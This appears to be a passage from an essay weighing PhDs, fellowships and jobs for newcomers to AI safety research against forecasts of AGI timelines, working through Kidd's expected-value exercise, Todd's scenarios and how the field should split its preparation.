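The arguments about supervisors, mental health, visas and credentials still hold about as well as when people first made them, and they apply no matter when automation comes. The argument about delay depends heavily on timelines. So does the argument about access to frontier models, because timelines are most likely to be short if today's leading techniques keep scaling, and Lawsen notes that those techniques are harder to study in a university.

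80,000 Hours still advises that timelines should not affect the choice much, because a person's fit for a particular PhD matters more than the delay. But 80,000 Hours assumes in its career review that transformative AI might plausibly arrive by the end of the 2030s. That was a reasonable basis for the advice when a five-year delay used up less than half the time likely to remain. Someone who expects agents to run most experiments by 2028 needs a much larger benefit from the degree to justify the delay. A commenter on Lawsen's post sensibly concluded that shorter timelines should raise the level of personal fit at which a PhD makes sense.

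Gleave reasoned that becoming a research lead takes around five years, so this path looks unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years and much better if it is ten years away. His reasoning still holds, but one reader pointed out that someone who expects transformative AI within ten years cannot count on having all ten.

Gleave described engineering jobs as a good way to learn how to carry out research. But agents now do much of that engineering work, and the employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for it, so a newcomer who turns down a PhD may have fewer of these jobs to choose from.

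### Kidd's exercise

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, proposed a way to make the decision in *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*. "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. Kidd was worried that people with little research experience were dropping everything to work on short timelines, where they could contribute little. The exercise has four steps:

1. Write down the probability that AGI arrives in each of several years. Kidd used 2027, 2032 and 2042.
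2. For each year, write the plan you would follow if you were certain of it.
3. Estimate how much each plan would reduce the chance of catastrophe.
4. Multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its year, and follow the plan with the highest result.

Kidd wrote the post in 30 minutes after a few hours of thought, apparently in early 2023, so its years need updating. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* roughly predicts that AGI will either arrive within about five years or take much longer, because growth in computing power and research will probably hit bottlenecks around 2028–32. That suggests using two early dates and one much later one.

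The example below is for a recent computer science graduate who has done one research project. All the numbers are illustrative, and the impacts are in arbitrary units. Kidd's score counts each plan only in the year it was made for: 2028 for the fellowship, 2031 for the job and 2040 for the PhD. The last column counts each plan in all three years.

| Plan | AGI in 2028 (35%) | AGI in 2031 (35%) | AGI in 2040 (30%) | Kidd's score | Score over all three years |
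|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship in 2027, then safety work | 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Engineering job, then a safety team | 1 | 5 | 9 | 1.75 | 4.8 |
| PhD from September 2027 | 0.3 | 2 | 12 | 3.6 | 4.4 |

The PhD scores highest by a wide margin on Kidd's method, but the job scores highest when each plan also gets credit for what it would achieve in the other years. The second calculation is better because the graduate has to live with the chosen plan whichever date turns out to be right. Kidd partly allowed for this by suggesting that risk-averse people blend their plans.

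Several readers objected that newcomers overestimate how much experience they need. One said that a few people had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in machine learning or AI. Another often heard people choose a PhD because they expected to have no impact if timelines were short, and thought these people were overlooking what they could do in governance and outreach. If the graduate's fellowship had an impact of 5 instead of 2 in the 2028 case, its total would rise to about 5.3, making it the best plan. But readers raised these objections before agents could run experiments, and many newcomers made their first contribution by running them. The objections are now more convincing for governance than for technical research.

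The choice of years can also change the result. A reader who expected AGI within five years asked why Kidd had not used 2024, 2026 and 2028, and Kidd replied that people could choose their own. In the example, moving the last date from 2040 to 2034 would leave the PhD graduate only about a year to use the degree. If that cut the PhD's impact from 12 to 4, its score on Kidd's method would fall to 1.2, below the job's. A result that changes when the exercise is repeated with different years is less trustworthy.

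Another reader noticed that people who treat the date of automation as certain overlook the value of what they could learn from a plan. A fellowship shows people within about three months whether they enjoy research and are good at it. This could save the graduate from spending five years on a PhD that doesn't suit them, but the table omits this benefit.

### What advisers and organisers recommend

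Benjamin Todd, interviewed by 80,000 Hours in May 2026, plans around three scenarios. In the first, the leading companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years and AGI by about 2030, as they predict. In the second, bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the third, computing power becomes too expensive to keep scaling, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

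Some people conclude that everyone should act as if the shortest timeline were true, because the world would be least prepared for it and each person could make more difference. Todd thinks this suits established people better than students. A new university student might not graduate before 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. Over time, a person's ability to help grows but the field becomes less neglected. Todd advises people to aim for the point where the two balance, which for most people is somewhat later than the shortest timeline.

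In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd recommends planning over five to ten years, since useful work may continue after AGI. He argues that a year of training that makes someone 20% more productive is worthwhile even with a five-year horizon, because it makes up for the lost work in four or five years. This is slightly too optimistic, because the person loses a year of work and gains back a fifth of a year in each later year. They make up the loss five years after the training ends, or six years after it starts. To come out ahead within five years of starting, they would need the training to raise their productivity by more than 25%.

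Todd's advice may already need adjusting. By November 2026 he thought Anthropic's research could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027, at the fast end of his first scenario. Students who agree should give more weight to what they could do in the next two years than Todd suggested in May.

*The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* puts more weight on the near term. It recommends that groups concentrate on graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. It advises organisers to direct technically skilled students who would need longer towards governance, where there is less to learn before contributing. It also advises organisers who already do impactful research not to give up research time to run the group. People partway through a PhD are among those it tells groups to look for, so it is not advising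 against PhDs.

The strategy dates from early 2025 and quotes a forecast in which Kokotajlo gave a 38% chance to 2025 and 2026. Those years are almost over. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to total 100% gives about a 39% chance to 2027–2029 and the same to dates after 2035. Kokotajlo's current median is 2030, two years earlier than the rescaled forecast's median, but a group that recruited only for the next three years would still be ignoring a large chance of later dates.

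### If everyone plans for the shortest timeline

If newcomers all choose the fastest route, few people will be trained to lead research in the 2030s. The shortage could also worsen over time, because fewer PhD students now would mean fewer supervisors later. One of Gleave's readers observed that academics willing to supervise safety students were already leaving for industry.

Each person's best choice depends on what others choose. In Cotton-Barratt's model, an extra person's value is inversely proportional to the number already preparing for the same scenario. If early automation were twice as likely as late automation, but nine in ten people were preparing for the early case, the next person would do 4.5 times as much good by preparing for the late case. If the field split two to one, in line with the probabilities, both choices would be equally good.

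Others think the split should lean further towards short timelines, because each person can achieve more if timelines are short. A reader of Kidd's post worried that if everyone did a PhD, the field would produce less research now. Lawsen doubted that it usually makes sense to allocate people by deciding what share of the community should do what. An individual can still ask which kind of preparation others are neglecting, but there seems to be no count of new AI safety PhD students to compare with the number of fellows.

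University groups can prepare for late automation more easily. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises leaders to document their work and train successors, because timelines may be longer than they expect and restarting a defunct group is much harder than handing over an active one.

### When each route is the better choice

A job is the best choice for someone who has an offer from a safety team with good supervision, especially if the team lets contributors propose their own projects. They can start contributing soon, and they may learn to lead without a degree. Gleave thinks even a machine-learning engineering job at a top safety nonprofit probably beats a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. A job running experiments others design is a weaker choice, because agents may soon do most of that work.

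A fellowship suits someone who can already program and do some research but has no such offer, or is unsure whether research suits them. It starts sooner than a PhD. Applications for the ten-week fellowship at Cambridge ERA:AI (2026) closed on 13 September, about four months before the 18 January start. Fellows should choose a project that gives them practice in designing measures or judging results, since skills in running experiments may be useful for only a year or two.

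A PhD makes sense for someone who wants to choose research questions, has a supervisor who works on safety and meets them often, and thinks there is a good chance that human judgment will still matter after about 2032. It is also reasonable for someone who has tried and failed to get a safety job. It is a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to run experiments, or who would have to spend the first few years on an unrelated topic.

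Newcomers can apply to PhDs now and choose between a PhD and a fellowship later. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (2024) estimates that applying takes a few days to a few weeks and costs around $80 per programme, and notes that many deadlines fall in mid-December. Someone who applies now could do a fellowship next summer and decide in September whether to start the PhD, with nine more months of evidence about their own ability and the pace of AI. Waiting until next December to apply would delay the start to autumn 2028.
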